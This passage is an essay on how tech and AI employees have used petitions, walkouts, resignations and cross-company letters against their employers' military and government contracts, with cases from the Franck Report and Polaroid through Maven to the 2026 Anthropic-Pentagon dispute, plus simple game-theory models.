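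In a famous example from *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job in a weapons laboratory. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and develop the weapons faster. Williams thought that George could still be right to refuse, because his own convictions matter to what he should do. A critic can reply that George is putting his wish to avoid guilt ahead of the lives of people those weapons may kill.

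The disagreement is about whether an engineer should refuse a project to prevent harm or to avoid taking part in it. The replaceability argument, that someone else would do the work anyway, is a serious challenge if she only wants to prevent harm, because she then has to work out what her replacement would do. It hardly affects her reason for refusing if she thinks taking part is itself wrong. But complicity is weaker when the work is less directly connected to the harm, so it applies much more clearly to an engineer who adapts a model to choose targets than to one who improved the same model's general capabilities two years earlier.

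### OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known threat by AI staff to resign together was an attempt to bring back a chief executive. At noon on Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board told Sam Altman that he was fired. The directors who removed him were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced in a statement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours, as did the head of research and a few other researchers.

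Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By Saturday evening, according to court filings examined by GeekWire, its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday OpenAI's board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman.

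On Monday OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of the 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. One was Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier. He later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

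Many employees also stood to lose money. They had been about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. She had also heard that one of OpenAI's investors had helped draft the staff letter.

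Microsoft made it easy for OpenAI's staff to carry out their threat to resign. On Tuesday its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised them jobs at their existing pay, according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*. Microsoft had estimated that hiring everyone would cost about $25 billion, or roughly $32 million per employee, including the value of the OpenAI shares they were due to receive. Nadella later testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to go to Microsoft's competitors. Those competitors were already trying to hire them, and Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, named Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, among the leading bidders.

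The board gave way late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman had texted Microsoft executives about possible directors, and they had rejected some. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, but the staff gained no seat. In a message published by OpenAI, Altman told staff that the company hadn't lost a single employee. Gulf News later reported that the share sale went ahead at the same $86 billion valuation.

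The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the affair for the new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the old board had acted within its authority, had not expected to destabilise the company, and had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not over product safety. The directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, one of the strongest governance rights in any company, but lost to employees who had no formal say in the matter.

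### Why the threat worked

Near unanimity left the board with no workable alternative, because it couldn't run OpenAI with only the 23 people who hadn't signed. Near unanimity also largely solved the free-rider problem. Employees who protest usually defy the executives who decide their pay and promotion, but here senior executives had signed too, so signing was safe and refusing may have felt riskier.

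Microsoft made the engineers' threat to resign believable by offering them jobs that paid almost as much as OpenAI did, alongside their colleagues and under their old boss. Microsoft could also supply the computers they needed and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

The board couldn't wait for tempers to cool because the share sale was due to end within weeks and rivals were making offers to the staff. If the directors could have held out until January, some of the signatories might have changed their minds.

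The threat could still have failed. The signatories alleged that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If the directors preferred this to Altman's return, they could have let everyone leave. Toner testified that they had also considered merging with Anthropic and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI (Lopatto, 2026). In the end they accepted Altman's return.

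Engineers who wanted to stop a profitable contract would have few of these advantages. Executives and investors would probably oppose them, and a rival would be unlikely to offer the whole staff jobs at full pay. The engineers would also give up money for their principles, whereas most of the staff in 2023 had a financial reason to sign.

### Resigning alone

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. In a statement quoted by NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she accepted that AI had a role in national security but said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and weapons that could kill without human authorisation, "deserved more deliberation than they got". Reuters' *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski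 resigns over Pentagon AI deal* reports that she called this a governance concern. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it would keep discussing the issues with employees and others.

She was senior and hard to replace, but the Pentagon was buying access to OpenAI's models, not its robots. Her departure may have set back the robotics team without making the contract harder to fulfil. The researchers who trained OpenAI's models could have done more damage by leaving, though only to future versions.

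In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned within hours of each other. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to new products and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Less than two weeks later it set up a board committee on safety and security that included Altman. The resignations may have contributed to the committee's creation, but they also left the people who shared Leike's concerns without their two most senior advocates inside the company.

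Such departures have become common. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February. In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

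Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew unusual support from colleagues who stayed. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two senior colleagues then publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade and that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more worried they were.

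One researcher's departure was unlikely to change either company's course. That same week, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. But Coxon was also writing for other researchers, and asked whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". If many of them stopped accepting the replaceability argument, its first premise would become less true.

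### Leaving to found a rival

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its direction, including how to make powerful AI safe. Because they left as a group, they kept the know-how and working relationships that made them valuable, and investors funded their new company.

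Anthropic's founders gained far more control than they could have had by staying at OpenAI. In 2026 they refused to let the Pentagon use their models without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, a decision that no OpenAI employee could have made alone. Anthropic also gave safety researchers who stayed at OpenAI a better alternative, since they could now threaten to join a well-funded competitor. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI.

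But a new rival also gives every other lab a reason to hurry. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over how it was building AI, then started a second company to build it. Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers better than OpenAI's did, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first". OpenAI would have faced competition from Google anyway, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic sped up the race.

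## Petitions and walkouts against an employer's contracts

An engineer who objects to a contract can also stay in her job and join colleagues in a petition, protest or walkout. These actions let employees voice their objections but give them no right to a say in the decision. Managers have no duty to answer a petition or meet its demands, and the law protects its organisers from punishment only in some circumstances.

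A petition with 4,000 signatures still shows managers roughly how many employees dislike a contract, and they can guess from it how many might leave or tell friends not to apply. If the petition leaks, customers and politicians also hear about the dispute, and their reaction may worry the company more than the signatures do.

### The atomic scientists in 1945

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project, sent the American government a report on how to use the atomic bomb. The Franck Report, named after the group's chairman, the physicist James Franck, recommended demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before any attack on Japan. The scientists feared that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international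 agreement on nuclear weapons. They thought other countries might overcome America's head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Leo Szilard, one of the report's authors, then organised a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July and signed by 70 people, asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. The petition went through the army, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August. Truman almost certainly didn't see it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later. The Allies had published surrender terms in late July, but for other reasons and without mentioning the bomb.

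The signatories had almost nothing to withhold. The Chicago laboratory had finished its main contribution, and the army had tested a bomb in New Mexico the day before the petition's date. Secrecy also kept them from appealing to Congress or the public, and they did not speak for all their colleagues. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month, the most popular option, chosen by 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. A general could easily read that option as approval for bombing a city.

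Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak openly, and helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army.

### Polaroid and South Africa

Polaroid's employees were free to go public, but it still took them seven years to get what they wanted. In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at the camera company's headquarters in Massachusetts, and Ken Williams, a photographer there, saw a sample identity card for a South African government department on a noticeboard. According to Dissent's *When Polaroid Workers Fought Apartheid*, they looked into it and found that the South African government was using Polaroid's instant cameras to make passbooks, which Black people had to carry to enter cities and white areas.

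They and a few colleagues formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, and about 200 people, not all of them employees, came to its first rally on 8 October. Two days earlier, Polaroid had assured staff in a memo that it refused to sell its identity-card system to the South African government for use in apartheid. According to the group's pamphlet, the company admitted later that autumn that its equipment had produced about 20% of passbook photographs. In a statement that November, the Movement (1970) demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa completely, state its position on apartheid publicly, and give its South African profits to liberation movements.

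Polaroid sent a delegation to South Africa and then announced an "experiment". It would stay in the country but ban sales to the government, including the army and police, and press its distributor to give Black workers better pay and training, according to African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. Polaroid also paid for Black education. In its pamphlet, the group put the cost at about $100,000 a year and claimed that the company spent nearly as much on advertising its response.

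South Africa was a small market for Polaroid, so leaving would have cost little in sales. But Edwin Land, the company's founder, expected that giving in would lead to "a series of new demands". Managers who think this way will resist even an inexpensive concession because it would set a precedent for the next petition.

In February 1971 Polaroid suspended Hunter and another organiser, Clyde Walton. In letters to them, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Officials Suspend Blacks Leading Boycott*, it accused them of a "deliberate campaign calculated to damage the well-being" of the company. It then fired them both. According to Dissent, Williams had already resigned in protest, but Hunter said in WGBH's *Polaroid Worker Who Protested Company’s Ties to Apartheid South Africa* (2019) that the company had fired Williams too.

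Hunter and Williams continued the boycott from outside the company, with help from students, unions and other supporters. In 1977 a Boston Globe reporter revealed that the distributor was still supplying the South African government by routing sales through a Johannesburg pharmacy and repacking the goods in unmarked cartons. Polaroid cut its business ties with the country on 21 November. UW Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa* describes Polaroid as the first major American firm to leave for political reasons.

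The organisers had little bargaining power as employees. Polaroid got rid of them within months and kept making cameras. But they could damage its reputation as a progressive company just as well after they left as before.

### Project Maven

Google's employees won a concession over Project Maven in about three months. They petitioned the company to cancel the contract and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) value the contract at $9m and count 4,000 signatures. Belfield gives 3,000 for April 2018, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, list 5,000 for May, so people probably kept signing.

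Google could easily afford to lose the $9m Maven contract, but leaked emails suggested that its managers thought this kind of work might grow to $250m a year. Many people also saw Maven as a trial run for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10bn.

A much smaller protest threatened that larger prize. To compete for secret government work, Google needed an "air gap", which physically separates machines holding government data from all others. The software engineers assigned to build it, whom colleagues called the Group of Nine, refused. Boag and colleagues write that Google didn't want to alienate or bypass such influential engineers, even though it would be at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft without the air gap. Nobody can say how much of the eventual concession was due to the nine and how much to the thousands of signatories. But the nine were hard to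 replace and could delay a product that Google needed for billions of dollars of future work, so each of them had far more leverage than each signatory.

In June Google announced that it would let the Maven contract run out the following year. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies designed mainly to injure people. This was less than the petition had asked for, because Google completed the existing contract and said it would keep working with the military in other areas. In October it dropped out of the competition for JEDI, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

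### Dragonfly and the walkout

In August 2018 journalists revealed that Google was secretly developing Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining that they didn't have the information they needed to make ethical decisions about their own work. A public letter in November asked Google to cancel the project. Belfield quotes two employees who warned that protesting one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, resigned.

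Google told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) counts this as a victory for employees, but they had powerful allies. The American vice president had publicly called on Google to stop. Google's privacy staff had also objected that the Dragonfly team was using data from a Chinese website without their knowledge, and news reports said that losing this data had crippled the project.

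The largest protest at Google was about how the company treated its staff. On 1 November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for part of the day. A newspaper had reported that Google paid a departing executive, Andy Rubin, $90m after he was accused of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The organisers' demands included a staff representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration, a contract term that requires employees to take legal complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

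Google refused the board seat. Within days it made arbitration optional for claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in February 2019 it extended the change to all disputes with its own employees. Many of the contractors who had walked out gained nothing, because the agencies that employed them could keep their arbitration clauses.

The concession cost Google little. No customer objected, and the company lost no revenue, though it risked the cost of some lawsuits. Boag and colleagues quote the labour organiser Jane McAlevey's rule that "high concession costs require high power", which fits both this case and the bargaining model.

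Petitions failed at other companies even at this high point. In February 2019, 290 Microsoft employees signed a letter against a $479m contract to supply headsets to the US Army. Microsoft kept the contract, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected.

### Nimbus and the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some employees objected that it could help Israel's armed forces. Google replied that the contract didn't cover highly sensitive or classified military work. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California, including one in the office of the head of its cloud business, and demanded that Google drop the contract. Google had police remove the protesters and fired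 28 employees, a total that later rose to about 50. Google said they had disrupted their colleagues' work, and the contract continued.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its AI principles. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) reports that employees had used the pledge to challenge military projects. Lovely reports that when a journalist asked Demis Hassabis whether he had compromised to keep pursuing advanced AI, he said no and cited growing geopolitical uncertainty and serious threats to democratic values. In 2026 employees wrote letters against military uses of Google's models, but the company still signed a classified deal with the Pentagon.

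The Next Web argues that the conditions behind the 2018 victory no longer exist. Google earned enough from advertising to forgo a few million dollars from the Pentagon, but classified AI is now a market worth tens of billions, and the Pentagon has shown that it will punish a company that refuses its terms. The Daily Herald links managers' harder line on protests partly to lay-offs, which have removed more than half a million technology jobs since 2023, and to a steep fall in advertisements for software developers. The weaker job market explains the treatment of ordinary developers better than that of leading AI researchers, whom companies still struggle to replace.

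### Microsoft and Unit 8200

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, began campaigning in 2024 for the company to end all its work for the Israeli military. Its members circulated a petition and interrupted company events, including a speech by Nadella in May 2025. Microsoft fired several of them. Also in May, the company announced that its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

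On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered a new review nine days later. The protests grew, and police arrested 18 people at the company's headquarters on 20 August. Microsoft fired four employees that month, two of them for a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. On 25 September Smith announced the restrictions. He said the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, and he thanked the newspaper. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

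The timing suggests the press report mattered more than the protests. Employees had campaigned for over a year without winning any restriction, and Microsoft acted about seven weeks after the article appeared. But the reporters had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so a few employees may have achieved more by talking to journalists than their colleagues did by protesting. Smith also had an obvious reason to credit a newspaper rather than people he had just fired, and the protests may have made it harder for managers to let the review drag on.

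| Case | What employees asked for | How many took part | What they got | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945 | A demonstration first; no attack unless Japan refused known terms | 7 authors, then 70 signatories | Nothing | – |
| Polaroid, 1970–77 | Complete withdrawal from South Africa | A handful of organisers; about 200 at the first rally | A ban on government sales, then withdrawal | The distributor secretly broke the ban; withdrawal followed in 1977 |
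| Maven, 2018 | Cancellation and a promise never to build technology for war | 3,000 to 5,000 signatories; 9 engineers who refused work | No renewal, and a pledge against weapons | The pledge lasted until February 2025 |
| Dragonfly, 2018 | More information, then cancellation | About 1,400 on the first letter | Cancellation | Google confirmed it in 2019 and has announced no revival |
| Google walkout, 2018 | Fairer treatment, including an end to forced arbitration | 20,000 | No forced arbitration for Google's own employees | Congress made part of it law in 2022 |
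| Nimbus, 2024 | An end to the contract | Small sit-ins; about 50 people dismissed | Nothing | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | An end to all work for the Israeli military | Small protests; 4 people dismissed in August | Some services disabled for one unit | Began in September 2025 |

### What the counts show

Famous cases can give a misleading picture of how common protests are and what they are about. Most counts of protests use an archive run by Collective Action in Tech, a project that also organises technology workers and so has a stake in the subject. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, who built the archive, searched English-language news for articles in which a word such as "petition" or "strike" appeared within 25 words of a word such as "employee". They included an event only if at least two current or recent technology workers had acted together over something that mattered to a wider public. About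 5% of entries came from readers. By March 2023 the online archive, which they kept updating, listed 506 actions (Tan and Nedzhvetskaya, 2020, *Collective Action In Tech*).

The archive covers far more than engineers' objections to contracts. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that 25 of the more than 300 actions up to 2020 involved AI, and ten of those opposed a particular contract. Some of the others were protests by delivery drivers and data labellers about their own pay and treatment. Boag and colleagues sorted the entries tagged as ethical into 150 separate actions, of which 73 were letters or petitions, 11 were protest strikes, and nine were cases in which workers set up their own institution, such as a union.

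Abdalla and a colleague identified 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers, including actions by individuals, in 11,859 American newspaper articles going back to the 1980s. Anonymous leaks made up 22% of the actions, quiet internal protests such as petitions another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common cause, at 28%, while war and Palestine together accounted for 14%. Actions peaked in the late 2010s.

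The yearly totals are hard to interpret. Progressive International (2021) published the archive's figures of 114 actions in 2019 and 119 in 2020, and warned that pandemic news might have crowded out reports of others. Anway's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* used the same project's data to count nearly 70 actions in 2021 and one in 2012, but it was about American workers, so its totals may not be comparable with Progressive International's. Some of the growth since 2012 must be real, but journalists also became much more interested in the subject after Maven. If coverage later fell, the totals could fall even if the number of protests did not.

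Both datasets must also miss many actions, since only about 40% of those Abdalla found were also in the archive. Seven American companies account for 58% of the archive's entries, which may partly reflect which companies reporters cover. Protests have continued. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Meta employees began a petition in May 2026 against a programme that collects data from their computers to train AI, and that more than 1,600 had signed by mid-June.

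A count of actions can't show how often protest works. The Maven petition and the Group of Nine's refusal each count as one action, though one involved thousands of people and the other nine. The Collective Action in Tech entry for Polaroid records two workers but can't show that the company gave in seven years later. Newspaper searches also miss plans that managers quietly drop because they expect trouble, and requests they grant before anyone tells a reporter. Even a complete list of outcomes wouldn't show how much employees contributed to them, since employees may be only one of several sources of pressure, as they were with Dragonfly and Microsoft.

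*Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) found that technology workers were more likely to protest about their own pay and conditions six months to a year after protests about social issues at their company. The researchers think the first protests create solidarity among colleagues and conflict with managers. Unpopular managers might provoke both kinds of protest, so the link may be only partly causal, but it suggests that even an unsuccessful petition can prepare people for other forms of joint action.

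### When another company takes the contract

Maven grew after Google withdrew. By 2025 Palantir's contract for the system had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion, more than 100 times the value of the work Google gave up. Lovely notes that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's models in classified settings through Maven, so engineers at another lab ended up contributing to the project Google's employees had opposed.

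The petition's signers argued that Google should not be in "the business of war". Engineers who only wanted to stay out of the project succeeded, but those who wanted to prevent AI-assisted drone strikes at best delayed them, and nobody has measured how long any delay lasted.

The same thing may have happened after Microsoft's decision in 2025. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's. If so, Unit 8200 had begun to replace Microsoft's services before Microsoft disabled them.

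A customer finds it harder to switch if the product has no close substitute or several suppliers withdraw at about the same time. The South African government kept obtaining Polaroid film secretly, which suggests that it had nothing as convenient. Boag and colleagues describe a broader withdrawal of facial recognition from police use. In 2018, about 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling the technology to the police. Amazon continued until June 2020, during the huge protests against police violence that followed the murder of George Floyd. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, three of the best-known suppliers, then suspended sales to the police within days of one another, though specialist firms such as Clearview AI still supplied them.

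Managers can also use the replaceability argument, by telling later petitioners that a competitor would supply the customer anyway. This argument was much stronger in 2026 than in 2018, because Google's competitors had by then signed similar deals with the Pentagon.

### Concessions that managers can take back

Google's managers wrote the AI principles themselves and never gave employees a say in changing them, so they could remove the pledge on weapons without breaking any agreement. The pledge lasted more than six and a half years, a substantial result for a petition, but managers removed it just as military demand for AI was becoming much more valuable.

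There is a case for letting managers revise such a policy. Many of the people who signed the Maven petition had probably left by 2025, and some who stayed may have changed their minds after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It isn't obvious that a promise made to one group of employees should bind the company indefinitely. But Google changed its policy without asking its current employees. Some internal checks survived the change. The Next Web reports that Google later withdrew from a $100m competition to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

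A concession can also fail while the policy remains in place. Polaroid banned sales to the South African government in 1971, but its distributor was breaking the ban in 1977, as a reporter showed with a copy of a receipt. Polaroid's managers denied knowing about it. Hunter and her colleagues couldn't check the distributor's compliance themselves, because they had no right to inspect its records and by then no longer worked for Polaroid.

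The end of forced arbitration has proved more durable because it changed what employees can do in court. Since 2022, federal law has also let Americans take claims of sexual harassment and assault to court even if they signed an arbitration agreement. Google could try to restore forced arbitration for other disputes, but it can no longer require arbitration for those claims.

Customers have done more than employees to get protections in writing. Abdalla reports that technology companies now sign contracts that bar them from cancelling because of pressure from workers. When Israel awarded the Nimbus contract in 2021, a finance ministry lawyer said its terms would stop Google and Amazon from shutting off services in response to a boycott. Even if the 2024 sit-ins had persuaded Google's managers, the company would probably have had to break the contract to do what the protesters asked.

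## Acting together across rival AI companies

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven didn't stop the work, because other companies took it over. Employees can stop a project only if every capable supplier refuses the work. Staff at Google and OpenAI tried to bring this about in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its models.

### Two games

Suppose a customer offers the same terms to two companies, and each must accept or refuse. The table scores each possible outcome for one company. A higher score means its managers prefer that outcome, given everything they care about, including money, reputation and staff morale.

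| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies refuse | 3 | 3 |
| This company accepts and its rival refuses | 2 | 4 |
| Both companies accept | 1 | 1 |
| This company refuses and its rival accepts | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, managers should do whatever they expect their rival to do. If the rival refuses, refusing yields 3 rather than 2, and if it accepts, accepting yields 1 rather than 0. Two companies that would both prefer joint refusal may therefore both accept because neither trusts the other to refuse.

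Let p be the chance that the rival refuses. Refusing then scores 3p on average, and accepting scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Refusing is better whenever p is more than one half. The managers therefore need only good evidence that their rival will probably refuse, even if it hasn't promised to.

The prisoner's dilemma differs only in that accepting alone is worth 4, perhaps because the customer would give all its business to the only willing supplier. Accepting scores 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than refusing. Both companies therefore accept and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had refused. Managers who know that the rival will refuse still do better by accepting, because their company then has the customer to itself.

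Employees can still change the result by lowering a company's score for accepting. If resignations, lost customers or bad publicity reduced that score by more than 1, the company would do better to refuse whatever its rival did. But employees need bargaining power to do this, whereas in the assurance game information is enough.

The companies could also agree with each other to refuse a customer, but this is risky in the United States, where courts can treat such an agreement between competitors as an illegal boycott under competition law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. AI companies that refused for ethical reasons might have a better defence, but their lawyers would probably tell them to decide separately. Employees can share views across companies more freely than chief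 executives can, but they can only report what the staff think.

### Anthropic's two limits

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Each contract was worth up to $200m and covered prototypes with uses from logistics to "warfighting". American defence and intelligence agencies already used Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

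The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the dispute developed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons by itself.

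Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

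The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The insults accompanied a serious argument about accountability, which was that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but can't remove Amodei. Anthropic replied that operational decisions belonged to the military, and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. A supplier can also decline to sell something without taking control of the military, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

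The designation made refusal much more expensive. Anthropic feared that the measures, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its contract. Suppose the customer imposes such a penalty by taking d points from any company that refuses. Refusing together then scores each company 3 − d, while accepting alone still scores 2. If d is between 1 and 2, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If d is more than 2, both companies do better if they both accept than if they both refuse.

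The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Banning all the leading labs at once would have been much harder, so their employees had a good reason to want a joint refusal.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Just before the deadline, Google and OpenAI employees circulated an open letter urging their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Their reasoning is almost exactly that of the assurance game.

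The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). An early tally in The Decoder gave 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half of the signers had given their names. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI as of 28 February. Fortune (2026) reported a total of nearly 900 by 10 March.

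That was fast growth, but OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025, so 93 people were about 2% of its staff. In November 2023, 97% of staff had signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The 2026 letter made a request, and its signers did not commit to resigning.

More than 100 of Google's AI staff sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had spoken in support of Anthropic's position. They asked for the same two limits on Gemini, Google's family of models. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reports similar letters from workers at Amazon and Microsoft.

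When Anthropic sued the government on 9 March, a group of 38 people working in AI, mainly at OpenAI and Google, filed an amicus brief (a submission from people who are not parties to the case) supporting it. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. A few days later, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in Anthropic's second case, in Washington. Employees rarely help a competitor in court, especially when their own employers could win the business it loses.

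The California judge cited the brief twice, including as evidence that the government's actions would deter people from speaking. But the government hadn't disputed that point, so the brief probably had little effect on the outcome.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the defence department, that it had the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said it signed because the armed forces needed strong AI models, as potential adversaries were adopting them, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and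 told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", essentially the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic wanted to ban the two uses even if the government considered them legal, whereas OpenAI's terms mostly followed existing law and policy.

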